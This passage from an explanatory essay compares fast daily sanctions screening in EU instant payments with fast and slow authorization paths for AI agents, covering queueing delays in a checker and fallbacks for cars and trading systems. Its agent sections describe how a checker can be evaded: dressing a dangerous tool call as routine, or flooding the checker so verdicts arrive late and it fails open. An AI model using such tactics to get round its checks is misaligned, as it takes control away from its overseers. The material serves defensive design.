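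The loss of a second check is probably a greater risk. If a listed person's own bank fails to recognise them, perhaps because it recorded an unusual spelling, the other bank might have caught the name in a payment, but it may no longer check payments for names. The law relies on every bank screening its own customers well, and countries must be able to fine a bank that fails to do so at least 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

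The proposal had support from both the regulator and the industry. The European Commission's October 2022 announcement, *Payments*, presented daily screening as a way to remove friction while keeping the sanctions effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Opinion on proposal for a regulation on instant credit transfers in euro* (2022) noted that mistaken matches were causing a high rate of rejected payments. The European Banking Federation backed the change. The law firm HFW's *SEPA and instant payments sanctions compliance* describes daily screening as well-established practice in the United Kingdom.

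The reservations were mainly about other laws. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on Article 5d (sanctions screening) of the proposal for a regulation* (2023) asked legislators to consider how the change would interact with other rules. AmCham EU's *Instant Payments*, a position paper from a business group, called for the screening provisions to fit better with banks' wider compliance duties. This concern has some force because the final regulation leaves in place banks' duties on money laundering and other kinds of sanctions, including those of countries outside the EU. A bank that still compares each payment with another country's sanctions list will still have false matches and only ten seconds to resolve them.

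It is too early to tell how well the change has worked. Banks must report each year what share of transfers they reject because of these sanctions, and Cyprus Mail's *EBA harmonises reporting for euro payments across the European Union* (2026) covers the European Banking Authority's work to make the reports comparable. Rejection rates will show whether there are fewer false alarms, but not how many payments to listed people get through. The Commission must evaluate the screening rule by October 2028.

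Daily screening works for this rule because a person's status on a list changes slowly and doesn't depend on the particular payment. A bank can't check for fraud this way, since a payment's size, timing or recipient may make it suspicious.

### Fast and slow paths for AI agents

A similar division appears in designs for AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to decide whether an agent may make a particular tool call. It notes that checking the task's scope, the origin of the arguments and the chain of delegation may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, far longer than a table lookup. An agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, and 200 checks of 200 milliseconds each would add 40 seconds.

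Under the proposed solution, calls the system has already verified as safe take a fast path, while new or riskier calls take a slow path that includes a full evaluation and perhaps a person's confirmation. For the insurer, looking up an office's opening hours could take the fast path, while emailing a file to a new address would take the slow one. The review recommends that payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions always need fresh approval from the owner. It also points out that logging actions afterwards can't prevent irreversible effects.

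The component that chooses the path has to be fast and hard to fool. An attacker can make a dangerous call look routine so that it skips the full evaluation, or provoke so many borderline calls that the slow path can't keep up. Surapani and colleagues call the second attack "denial-of-authorization" and say it has no close classical counterpart. That seems overstated, because attackers have long disabled web services by flooding them with expensive requests. But the consequences can be worse here, because the flood lets violations through if the checker fails open and stops everyone's legitimate work if it fails closed.

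*Toward LLM-Assisted Policy Enforcement at the Kernel Boundary* (May 2026) shows how long the slow path can take even without an attacker. It describes a system for coding agents on Windows. When an agent's program tries to open a file, start a process or use the network, it makes a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system. The system holds each call until there is a verdict, and sends ambiguous cases to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

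The researchers ran 1,247 events through the part of the system that produces verdicts. To reduce calls to the model, the default settings held events for up to two seconds and sent them in batches of up to ten. With these settings, 65 per cent of the events that went to the model took longer than the four-second limit, and the slowest 1 per cent took more than 7.7 seconds. Cutting the wait to half a second reduced the share of late verdicts to 7 per cent but required 71 per cent more calls to the model. Even at that rate, if delays were independent, an agent with 100 events sent to the model would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting every verdict in time.

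The system also had a fast path that compared events with six patterns of clearly dangerous actions. At first this comparison ran in the same single-threaded program that called the model, so it often had to wait while the model processed other events. The slowest 1 per cent of comparisons took over 3.6 seconds. When the researchers moved the same six patterns to the point where events first arrive, that figure fell to 1 millisecond. A fast check therefore needs its own queue as well as simple rules. The patterns covered only about 14 per cent of events, so most still needed the model. The tests ran without the component that holds system calls, so they measured how late the verdicts were but not how the delays would affect a working agent.

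### Why a busy checker becomes so slow

A shared checker can miss deadlines even when each check is short, because requests have to wait for one another. Suppose it takes 100 milliseconds per check on average, so it can handle 10 requests a second. In the standard textbook model, requests arrive at random, checking times vary randomly around their average, and the checker takes requests in order. If *μ* is the number of requests it can handle per second and *λ* the number that arrive, then

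$$\text{average time} = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{share taking longer than } t = e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

These times include both waiting and checking.

| Requests per second | Average time | Slowest 1 per cent take at least | Share over 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | Almost none |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 2.3 s | 0.03% |
| 9 | 1 s | 4.6 s | 1.8% |
| 9.5 | 2 s | 9.2 s | 14% |
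| 9.9 | 10 s | 46 s | 67% |

The time a checker takes to clear a backlog depends on its spare capacity, *μ* − *λ*, which is the rate at which it can check requests minus the rate at which they arrive. If a checker can handle ten requests a second and a burst leaves ten waiting, it clears the backlog in about two seconds when five new requests arrive each second. When nine arrive each second, it needs about ten seconds, and another burst may well arrive before it finishes. When more than ten arrive each second, the queue keeps growing, as it did when ARCADE's server was overloaded.

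An attacker can therefore make most verdicts late with few extra requests. When requests already arrive at nine a second, adding one about every 1.1 seconds raises the share of late verdicts from 1.8 to 67 per cent. Ordinary agents can cause the same delays by accident if they resubmit requests that time out, because each retry adds to the load.

The insurer can protect the checker by limiting how many slow checks each agent or customer may request, so that many requests from one source delay only that source. The checker should also discard requests whose deadline has passed, because nobody will use the verdict. Spare capacity helps most. With nine requests arriving per second, adding an identical checker that shares the queue would reduce the average time from 1 second to about 0.13 seconds.

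### Seconds and milliseconds

A chat agent can usually wait for a check to finish. Zheng and colleagues estimated that one turn of a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds, so a half-second check adds 5 to 25 per cent. Part of the check can also run while the model is still writing. The insurer's system can look up the customer's consent as soon as it knows who the customer is, and then it only has to judge the finished text. If that takes too long, the agent can tell the customer that it needs another minute.

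A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in half a second and more than 230 metres in 7.7 seconds, the delay at the slow end of the system-call tests. Blocking the action until the check finishes does not make the car safe, because a car that receives no new command keeps moving. It needs a fallback that the checker has already approved, such as a plan for braking to a stop in its lane. As in model predictive shielding, the car adopts a new plan only if the checker confirms in time that a safe stop will still be possible, and otherwise follows the old fallback. The checker has to keep renewing its approval of the fallback, because hard braking that was safe on an empty road may be dangerous once a lorry is close behind.

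A trading system has even less time, but it usually has an easier fallback, which is to not send the order. Its position then stays the same, and it loses only the chance to trade. This is why Rule 15c3-5 can require brokers to reject any order that fails a check. But blocking an order that would reduce a risk the firm already has, such as an order to sell shares while their price is falling, can increase the firm's loss. The firm therefore needs limits that allow such orders.

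Neither the car nor the trading system can wait for a language model to check each action. At Knight's average rate, more than 11,000 trades would go through in 7.7 seconds. A model could still help with brokers' post-trade surveillance, or suggest new limits overnight for people to review before the market opens.
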